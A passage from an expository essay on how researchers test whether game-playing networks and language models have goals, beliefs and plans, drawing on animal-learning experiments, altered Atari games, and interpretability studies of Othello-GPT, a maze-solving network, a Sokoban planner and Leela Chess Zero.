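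In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action intentional. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on the current value of its outcome, which can be tested by devaluing the outcome. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on the animal's knowledge that it causes the outcome. Chicks in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger failed the belief criterion. Their food bowl moved in the same direction as they did but twice as far, so it retreated when they approached and followed them when they walked away. The chicks wanted the food, but they kept chasing the bowl, so their approach didn't depend on whether approaching worked.

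Abel and Ho put moving an outcome in the same category as making it worthless. Under Heyes and Dickinson's distinction between belief and desire, moving the water in a maze tests belief more than desire, because the water is worth as much as before and only the way to get it has changed.

### Devaluing an outcome for a network

Devaluation can separate an agent that plans from one that has only stored values. Suppose that pressing a lever costs an agent 0.1 and produces a pellet, that eating the pellet earns 1, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The agent learns the value

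Q(press) = −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8,

compared with 0 for doing nothing. The trainer now removes the lever, puts pellets in front of the agent and gives it −1 for each one it eats. It learns to leave them alone, so a pellet is now worth 0. When the lever comes back, an agent that consults a world model works out −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1 and doesn't press. An agent with a table of stored values still finds 0.8 under "press", because nothing in the second phase corrected that entry.

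With a neural network, the trainer would need some precautions. The network uses the same weights to compute many values, so training on pellets could accidentally lower the value of pressing. Adams and Dickinson's control group solves this. A second copy of the network learns to avoid a food it never had to press for, and the trainer compares the two copies. The trainer must also keep old lever presses out of the second phase. If DQN replayed a stored press, the correction would pull Q(press) down towards −0.1 even though the agent had never planned anything. The trainer also has to stop all learning before the test, just as the rats were tested without pellets.

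To test the belief criterion, the trainer could let the agent observe that pellets now arrive whether or not anyone presses the lever. An agent that remembers recent events or accepts instructions could learn of such a change without further training. For example, a language model playing a trading game might read that the shop has stopped buying gems. If it then stops collecting them, it has connected that fact with its reason for collecting them. An order to stop collecting gems would test only whether the model follows orders.

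### Surface cues

In Atari's Pong, the built-in opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above. This keeps the opponent's paddle nearly always level with the ball, so an agent can return the ball well by watching that paddle. Blüml and colleagues report that maps of which pixels influenced a trained agent's actions highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to be attending to everything relevant. To find out whether it relied on the opponent's paddle, they had to break the link between that paddle and the ball, so they altered the game's memory to keep the opponent still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

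This should not make the game harder, since the opponent's movements at that moment don't affect where the ball will go. But the DQN agent went from winning by an average of 19 points to losing by an average of 15. An agent that tracked the ball itself would be unlikely to do so much worse, although the unfamiliar image of a motionless paddle could account for part of the drop.

Researchers altered Atari-style games in this way much earlier. Kansky and colleagues, in *Schema Networks* (2017), trained a standard agent of the time, A3C, on their own version of Breakout and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A3C averaged 0.6 points with the raw image and 11.1 when it also received labels for the objects. They concluded that A3C had not learned that its actions move the paddle and that the paddle moves the ball. They give no score for A3C in the unaltered game, so readers can't calculate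 how much moving the paddle lowered its score.

Kansky and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned which bricks were worth hitting. In training, six colours of brick earned a point and two lost one, and the bad bricks were scattered at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and the bad ones on the other. A3C averaged −3.8 with the raw image and 1.6 with the object labels, and they saw no preference for the good side. Their own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another and planned with them, averaged 5.8.

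### Easier games and worse scores

An agent may fail on a harder version of a game because of the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on versions that they expected people to find no harder. They recruited well over a hundred people online, at least eight for each of 15 games. Everyone practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 to set a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original. The table gives average scores before and after the change, excluding extreme results. IMPALA uses a different training method from DQN and a more complex network.

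| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still as the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop, so a chicken can cross the road safely | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
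| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Blüml and colleagues express each change as a fraction of the player's lead over random play. A random Pong player scores −20.6 in both versions, so the DQN's lead fell from 39.6 to 5.6, a loss of 86%. People's lead rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. Across all the games tested, people improved in 13, did slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Even IMPALA lost more than half its lead in 10 of the 15 games.

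The comparison is less even than it looks. People always played the altered version last and could learn during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents had stopped learning, so some of the human improvement may come from practice. People also had lower scores to begin with, and so less room to fall. The DQN's score in altered Pong was about the same as people's score in ordinary Pong, and IMPALA's reduced score in red Breakout was still seven times the human score. The results do show that a high score in the original game is weak evidence of what an agent will do after a change that people barely notice.

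Making a game easier could also help one agent and hurt another. In the shooting game StarGunner, stopping the enemy flyers raised the DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 but cut the score of PPO, another standard agent, from 29,288 to 4,244. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster, easily modified set of Atari games, still describes the Atari games as far from solved, because agents often get their high scores from shortcuts.

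### Collections of local rules

Someone who keeps her right hand on the wall will eventually reach any spot in a maze whose walls are all connected. She will turn back at dead ends and carry on after interruptions. Success after the goal is moved is good evidence against a memorised route, but not against wall-following, because that rule would nearly always succeed too.

The observer could instead place the goal next to a free-standing block of wall. A walker who starts at the outer wall would then keep going round without reaching the goal. The observer could also open a short cut. A walker following the rule would take it only if it happened to lie along the wall, while an agent that represents the goal and knows the maze should take it anyway.

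An agent with many such rules should be competent wherever one of them applies and fail abruptly where none does. The results for Freeway fit this pattern. Blüml and colleagues tested agents in two versions of the game with stopped cars, one of which had the cars at the edge. PPO scored 31 in the ordinary game, 39 with the cars stopped at the edge, and 7.6 in the other version. IMPALA scored 11 with the cars at the edge and 35 in the other version. An agent that wanted to get the chicken across and understood that a stationary car can't run it over should have coped with both. A rule such as "go when the car has passed" would fail if a car never passed, but that rule is a guess, since we can't tell from the scores which rules the agents had.

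### Help from outside the network

Some of what looks like foresight may come from code that programmers wrote. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves by searching ahead, using a trained network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. DeepMind gave the whole program an Elo rating of 5,185, and gave the network 3,055 when it played its first choice without any search. If the usual Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would beat the whole program about once in 200,000 games. Whether the search belongs to "the agent" depends on the question. It does if the question is whether the program plans. Finding out what training produced requires testing the network with the search switched off.

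The system that Kansky and colleagues built averaged 41 points with the shifted paddle, where A3C got 11 at best. But its programmers had written the procedure that picked the earliest reward it could reach and worked back to the actions needed, and they had given it a description of the objects instead of raw pixels. Its score is good evidence that it had learned how balls and paddles behave, but not that training gave it the goal of scoring points, because the programmers had already coded that goal.

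Even a learned world model may contribute less to an agent's play than the agent's design suggests. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that had learned partly from play simulated by their own world models. When tested separately, the world models were much weaker than the agents' play had suggested, and the same gap was widespread across 26 Atari games.

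With language models, the prompt often helps the model play. It may list the legal moves or include instructions to check for threats or think again after a blunder. Researchers can test for this by removing these aids one at a time and seeing how play changes, or by giving the same aids to a much weaker model and seeing how well it plays.

### What the observer adds

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher exhibited a horse called Clever Hans, who answered sums by tapping his hoof. Hans was nearly always right, but when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans was nearly always wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop at that movement, which let him give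 the right answer without doing the arithmetic.

Someone using a language model to play chess can make the same mistake. If she asks "Are you sure?" only after bad moves, the model can improve its play by changing its move whenever she asks. She is supplying some of the chess knowledge that she credits to the model. Pfungst's remedy works here too. The question should come from someone who can't play chess, or from a script that asks at random.

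Observers can also read a purpose into play without influencing it. A spectator who sees a Go program take a corner after 40 moves may decide that it was aiming for that corner all along, though she could have explained the capture of a different corner just as well. Asking her to write down her predictions before each move would expose this, because a purpose she invents afterwards can't help her predict the moves.

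In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His dog Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch. Tony then took weeks to learn to do it promptly. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

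Morgan's canon guards against projecting human faculties onto an agent, but it can't replace comparing how likely the behaviour is under each explanation. It recommends the lower explanation when both fit, whereas a good test uses a case where one fits better. It is also unclear what counts as "lower" in a program. A table of responses like Block's is simple in kind but enormous, while a short planning procedure might do the same job. Morgan later added that the canon allows a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. For a network, that evidence could come from its internal activity.

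### The right moves in the wrong order

Language models may also reproduce how strategic play looks on average without following the strategy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rock-paper-scissors to separate these abilities in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*. Some players chose at random with fixed frequencies, such as half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. Others followed a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move.

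Suppose the copier plays against the half-rock player. The copier's moves will also be about half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. A language model that mistakes the copier for another half-rock player, and continues the game on that basis, will get the frequencies exactly right. But each of its moves will match the copying rule with a probability of only

0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375.

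It would produce ten correct copies in a row only about once in 18,000 attempts, so a run of ten is strong evidence for the rule. The frequencies are not evidence for or against the rule.

Wang and colleagues first gave models records of play and asked them to identify each player's strategy from a list of 19. All seven model configurations were worse on average at recognising players who followed a rule than players who didn't, though for GPT-5 the difference was not statistically significant. Longer records didn't help. GPT-5-mini recognised 58% of the rule-followers from 100 rounds and 40% from 1,000. A simple statistical program that compared the likelihood of each strategy on the list made no mistakes, so the records contained enough information to identify the strategies.

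A model could misidentify a strategy and still get the frequencies almost exactly right. This happened for 41.8% of the 282 misidentified strategies, where changing 2% of the moves would have been enough to correct the frequencies.

Recognising a strategy didn't guarantee that a model could carry it out. In one test, the models saw the true record of the game and had to supply only the next move. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 93% of the time in its reasoning mode and 53% in its ordinary mode. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and GPT-5-mini 54%. Even when GPT-5-mini had named the player correctly, it got the next move right only 70% of the time. Models also followed the right rule while misnaming the player. When a rule depended on the last two rounds, DeepSeek's reasoning mode still recognised the players but followed their rules less strictly.

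The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning effort, so stronger systems may well do better. The prompts also listed the possible strategies and explained how to check for them, so recognising a strategy meant choosing from a list, which is easier than working out an unknown opponent's strategy.

### When an agent fails the test

A failure counts against a goal only if an agent with that goal would probably have passed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an altered screen is so confusing that an agent with the goal would fail 80% of the time and an agent with only a habit would fail 90% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the agent has the goal by 0.8 / 0.9, which hardly changes them.

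In Breakout, a PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, a change that is trivial for people. Blüml and colleagues also tested an agent trained by the same method that saw the objects only as silhouettes, and its score barely changed, from 259 to 256. This suggests that the first agent failed because it could no longer pick out the paddle and ball. If so, its failure is not evidence about what it was trying to do with them.

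Poor aim could similarly explain A3C's results with the good and bad bricks. An agent that could tell the colours apart and preferred the good ones would still score near zero if it couldn't direct the ball to one side. Kansky and colleagues could have checked this by rewarding A3C for hitting one side of an all-good wall. If it had learned to do that, its near-zero score with the mixed bricks would be much better evidence that it either couldn't tell the colours apart or didn't prefer the good ones.

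Rats can fail a devaluation test because they don't know that the outcome has lost its value. In one set of experiments, experimenters trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then fed them before the test. The rats pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when full. The other rats pressed as if they were still hungry, although their pressing might have depended on what they expected the pellets to be worth.

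*The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) describes rats with damage to a part of the brain involved in taste. They learned to press a lever and pull a chain for food as well as other rats did. After eating their fill of one food, they cut back less than usual on working for it, but only when the test delivered no food. The title presents this as evidence about memory for how much a food is worth. If that is right, an experimenter who tested these rats only without food would have mistaken a memory failure for a habit.

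## What has been found inside game-playing networks

Researchers could mistake a memory failure for a habit in the brain-damaged rats because they could not directly observe what the rats remembered. They can record and change any number a neural network computes while it plays, but working out what those numbers represent is hard.

Beckmann and Queloz explain the task with a story about Othello. Someone playing the game hears a bird calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. She then finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches her board exactly, and concludes that the bird is tracking the game and using the seeds to choose its calls. The grid doesn't quite justify that conclusion, because the bird might lay out seeds for one reason and choose its calls in some other way. She could check by swapping one seed for the other sort. If the next calls are legal on the board the seeds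 now show but not on the real one, the bird is using the seeds.

### Probes and interventions

Finding the seeds corresponds to probing. Researchers run a network on thousands of positions, record its internal activity for each one, and train a probe to predict some fact about the position from that activity. They then test the probe on positions it was not trained on. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activity for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest sum. Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 1), and the probe has learned the weights (1, −1) for "my disc" and (−1, 1) for "opponent's disc". The sums are 2 and −2, so the probe outputs "my disc".

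An accurate probe shows that the network's activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, the number of lives left in Breakout is on the screen, so a probe could read it from DQN's input even if nothing later in the network depends on it. A large probe may also compute some of the information itself, for instance by reconstructing a board from a list of moves that the network only passes along. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on an untrained network, or on the raw input, and see how much worse it does.

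Swapping a seed corresponds to a causal intervention. To make the network in the example treat the disc as the opponent's, researchers can add twice the weights for "opponent's disc" to its activity:

(3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 3).

The edit mathematically guarantees that the probe will now output "opponent's disc", so the evidence comes from whether the network's moves change to match the edit. Researchers can also set some activity to zero (ablation) or copy in activity from a run on a different position (patching).

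### A network that plays legal Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random, so neither was trying to win. The network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

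The best probe misjudged 1.7% of the squares on the trained network, while the same kind of probe misjudged 26.2% on an untrained one. About half the squares are empty on average, and the list of moves shows which ones, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc at random would do about as well as the one on the untrained network, with an error rate of about 25%. Training added information about the colours, which depend on every flip so far.

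The successful probe was nonlinear. Linear probes misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the failure to the labels. A linear probe trained to classify each disc as black or white got at most 75% of squares right, but one trained to classify it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent got 99.6% right.

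A small example shows how changing the labels could make such a difference. Suppose the network stores *m*, which is 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and *t*, which is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can separate these cases, so a linear probe can read off *m* but not the disc's colour.

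Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's internal activity to change one disc at a time in its representation of the board. In each of 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's leading predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit, because they still fitted the real board, and 0.10 with it. The network therefore uses its representation of the board, though perhaps not for everything. From about the middle of the game, it often settled on the legal moves before the stage of processing at which the probes could recover the whole board.

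*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support for the hypothesis from seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. These results bear mainly on the last of the four claims someone might make about the Breakout tunnel, that the agent understands, because the network has learned something about how moves change the board. They don't bear on whether it represents a goal.

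### Whose categories a probe finds

A probe can test only for the categories that researchers choose. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that most people would picture the Othello board as black and white discs, whereas the network plays each side in turn. Someone could object that researchers who probe a network read their own categories into it. The two sets of results for Othello-GPT make this objection plausible, because changing the labels changed the conclusion about how the network represents the board.

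Interventions provide evidence against the objection that "my disc" is only the researchers' category. If it were, adding the corresponding weights to the network's activity should have disrupted its predictions or left them unchanged. Instead, the predictions changed to the legal moves on exactly the board the researchers had in mind, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the objection were right. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also takes the interventions to confirm that the representation has a causal role.

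But the reply doesn't show which categories the network uses. Interventions based on black and white, which needed a more elaborate procedure, left only 0.12 errors. On any turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is, so the two interventions make the same change. The case for "mine" and "yours" rests on simplicity and on parts of the network that respond only to one player's moves. Researchers may also fail to look for a category that the network uses. Nanda and colleagues found, to their surprise, that Othello-GPT keeps track of which discs have just been flipped. When they cancelled this signal for one disc, the network's predictions largely matched a board where that disc had not been flipped.

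### The cheese and the corner

In their work on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. One of these networks was trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right-hand corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this network on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

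Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. This suggests something closer to attraction by sight than to route planning, since cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away.

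About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers appeared wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred action at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

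The researchers also tried changing a single number out of 32,768, by setting one square of one channel to a high value. This often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, even past real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right-hand corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

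Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations that researchers can retarget. The edit changes where the network goes, but it might do so by changing where the cheese seems to be. If somebody wafts the smell of cheese from an empty corner and a rat runs there, the rat has a false belief about the cheese, but its goal hasn't changed. One of their results fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference that cheese makes to the network's activity, the network often behaved as though it couldn't see any cheese. Adding the same difference did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese, though one might expect it to if the difference represented how much the network wanted the cheese.

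The study is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because an internal state that tracks the cheese helps steer the network wherever the cheese is. It is weaker evidence that the network represents a goal. Like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, the channels could be a record, in this case of where the cheese is, and the network's tendency to approach cheese could lie in the connections that use this record.

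### Plans in a Sokoban network

A network might also represent what it is going to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network has a memory and processes each position three times before it moves, but its designers did not give it a world model or a search procedure.

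Bush and colleagues tested separately whether the network forms plans, whether it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and whether they influence what it does. For the first test, they trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that the network stored for that square and had just 160 weights, so it was very unlikely to have solved the level itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the level but not the network's activity. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

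The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several places at once, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as though the network were using the time to improve its plan. Extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the stage of training when the probes began to find good plans.

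The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic. It consists mainly of examples in which a short route appears, turns out to be blocked and is replaced by a longer one.

To test whether the network's plans influence its moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for interventions at each of the network's three layers, with random weights for comparison.

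| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the network from it. The results are still convincing for the player's route, but much less so for the box's route in the first layer. In every successful case, the boxes still ended up on the targets. The intervention changed the plan but not the outcome, as one would expect if the plan served a goal. This also means that the state it changed was not the goal.

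### How the network finds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design makes its plans. They could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of routes. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that the player or a box will move right from there. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

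Editing the channels also changed the network's next action more reliably than editing along the directions that probes had found. For the player's movements, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe directions. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given weight to channels that varied with the plan but did not contribute to it. A probe can therefore predict a plan accurately while partly misidentifying where the network represents it.

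The network builds a route in stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Each time it processes the position, fixed patterns of connections extend these marks a little further, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

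The third stage is better evidence of evaluation than Bush and colleagues' examples, because it shows how a bad consequence further along a route can remove the route. The connections also contain part of a world model, since they encode which square each movement leads to. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these connections 1.4 times as strong, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

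The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, which an observer might take as a sign that it has the goal of saving steps. The preference came from training, which penalised every step by 0.1, but the network doesn't need to compare lengths to act on it. The numbers in the path channels don't get smaller as a route gets longer. The network takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner in the search. By exploiting this timing, the researchers got the network to take the longer route.

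Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They make a strong case that it searches. On accounts of understanding that require grasping connections, it also understands something about Sokoban, because how it evaluates a route depends on the obstacles along it. To test whether its plans also account for the square behind the box, where the player must stand to push it, an experimenter could block only that square and check whether negative numbers appear along the box's path.

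### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally searches through possible moves with the help of a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched the search off to test whether the network looks ahead by itself (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one didn't, because those were the most likely to need looking ahead. The results therefore concern such positions, and the network may well play others by rules of thumb.

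In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it computes about h4, where the rook won't move until White's next turn. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test this by patching one square at a time. They made a small change to the position that ruined the winning move but hardly affected a weaker network's choice. They then ran the stronger network on the altered position and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original position.

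In the tenth layer, patching the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the square of the first move and the square where the position had been altered, patching the most important of the other squares lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. One connection carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first, and cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify White's second move with 92% accuracy.

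Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for later moves in the same network. If each side's moves are counted separately, White's second move is the third in the sequence. Cruz found signs of the fifth and seventh, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low and only better than on a random network. How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the pattern of captures. In positions with two good lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both.

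His probes could also find the opponent's replies, although patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network uses them. The replies may be decodable without affecting the network's choice of move, or patching may have missed an indirect effect. A chess plan that ignores the opponent's replies is usually a bad one, but in many of these puzzles the reply is an obvious recapture. The two studies support the claim that the network represents future moves and uses them, but they don't identify a state that represents winning.

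### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that a game-playing network often settles on the winning move in an earlier layer but then plays a wrong one. The network's activity passes through 15 layers before it produces a move. They fed the activity from earlier layers straight into the part that produces moves, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the winning move and the full network did not.

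Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the network looked ahead much as usual. It represented the later moves of the solution, and disturbing these representations made the solution less likely. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the network kept the solution until the final step of the last layer. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution.

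To test this, the researchers worked out which change in the network's activity would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied that change near the end of processing. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed 129 that it had solved before.

Not every recovery shows that the network had suppressed a solution. In the ordinary set, the same change let the network solve 62.4% of the puzzles whose solutions it had found and then dropped, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so a network that plays more aggressively will find more of them anyway. The difference between the two figures suggests that the network had already worked out part of the answer to the puzzles it had dropped.

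Sandmann and colleagues write that the network "demonstrably understands the winning continuation" in the positions it got wrong. They had kept only puzzles in which the network, after the correct first move was played for it, gave each of its own later moves a probability above 50%. But a player can complete a combination without having foreseen it. Similarly, the part of the network that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases, but it had been shown that position. Neither result shows what the network had worked out before it moved.

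The evidence from the earlier layers is more relevant, though some of it may be luck. The middle layers favour checks and captures, and 76.9% of the winning moves were checks, so a crude rule such as "give check if possible" would find many solutions. But in 29.9% of the puzzles where the solution was still in the lead just before the last layer and patching showed that the network was looking ahead, cutting the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had found removed the solution from the lead. In those cases, at least, the solution was ahead because of the moves that would follow it, so luck is not the whole explanation.

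A wrong move is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it looks. A human player may work out a sacrifice correctly, lose her nerve and retreat. Most people would say that she understood the position but didn't trust her calculation. On Queloz and Beckmann's polyphonic view, the network likewise has some understanding that only weakly influences its moves, but it doesn't understand what it is doing in that game, because the sound mechanism doesn't determine its play. This seems fair for the puzzles where looking ahead had made the solution the leading candidate, but too generous for those where an early layer may have found it by chance.

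The failure didn't come from a training objective that rewards caution. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the winning move. They think such positions were probably missing from training, and that a preference that usually works carried over to these puzzles.

### A language model with a blurred map

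The other networks in this section learned a single game, but Arghal and colleagues studied a language model, the one that made detours to fetch a useless key. They also tested it on ordinary grids and examined its internal activity. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference to how well the model played. A model that had only learned to head right and down would have done much worse on some of these grids. The result supports the claim that the model's behaviour is goal-directed, though the detours qualify that claim. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key.

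Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to identify what was on each square. A non-linear probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time. It located the model's position and the goal only roughly, usually within two squares, and it was poor at finding walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. But on an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the player closer to the goal, so quite a few wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance.

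They could also partly decode the model's plans. Before the model had reasoned in words, a probe predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, though routes on a grid often repeat a direction, so guessing the same direction five times would do better. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to predict, but the map was harder to decode.

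The interventions were less successful than with the other networks. Arghal and colleagues patched in activity from grids where the player or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computes about the grid is much like showing it another grid. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between the map and the model's moves, so the model might not use the map to choose them.

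### A map, a plan or a goal

To isolate a goal, researchers would have to change what an agent is trying to bring about without changing its map or its ability to find a route. Finding a square labelled "goal" on the language model's map doesn't do this. The probe learned to find that square just as it learned to find walls, and a model whose goal was to avoid the square would also need to represent its location.

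Of these studies, the one on the maze network comes closest to showing a change of goal, but a false belief about where the cheese is would explain the effects of the edits about as well. Editing the Sokoban network to represent a target where there is none would raise the same doubt. A clearer test would be to make the network keep boxes *off* the targets while it still uses the same channels to find routes. If changing one internal state did this in levels new to the network, the effect would be hard to explain as a false belief about where things are.

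The chess experiment differs because making Leela's network less cautious about threats changes what it favours without giving it false information about the board. This looks more like altering a preference. But safety is normally a means to winning, and the altered network still plays to win. Sandmann and colleagues also chose the change by calculating what would shift the network's moves in the desired direction, so the change's success doesn't show that the network has a separate state for how much safety matters.

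Goals are also harder to find by probing than maps are, because a probe learns from contrasts, such as positions where a square is empty and positions where it isn't. The Sokoban network has only ever had to put boxes on targets, so there are no examples of it doing anything else. Its goal may be built into its connections, for example by making every route start from a box or a target, without any activity that varies with the goal. A language model's goal can change with the prompt. An experimenter could ask it to reach a square in half the runs and avoid the same square in the other half, train a probe to tell the two apart, and then swap the state the probe found.

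## Whether understanding must carry over to new opponents and new games

Researchers found plans inside the chess and Sokoban networks, but only in the games those networks had trained on. Some people hold that an agent must demonstrate understanding in unfamiliar conditions, because practice alone can produce the right moves in familiar ones. Others reply that understanding can be limited to one domain, as human expertise often is. A chess grandmaster who takes up Go plays like a beginner but still understands chess.

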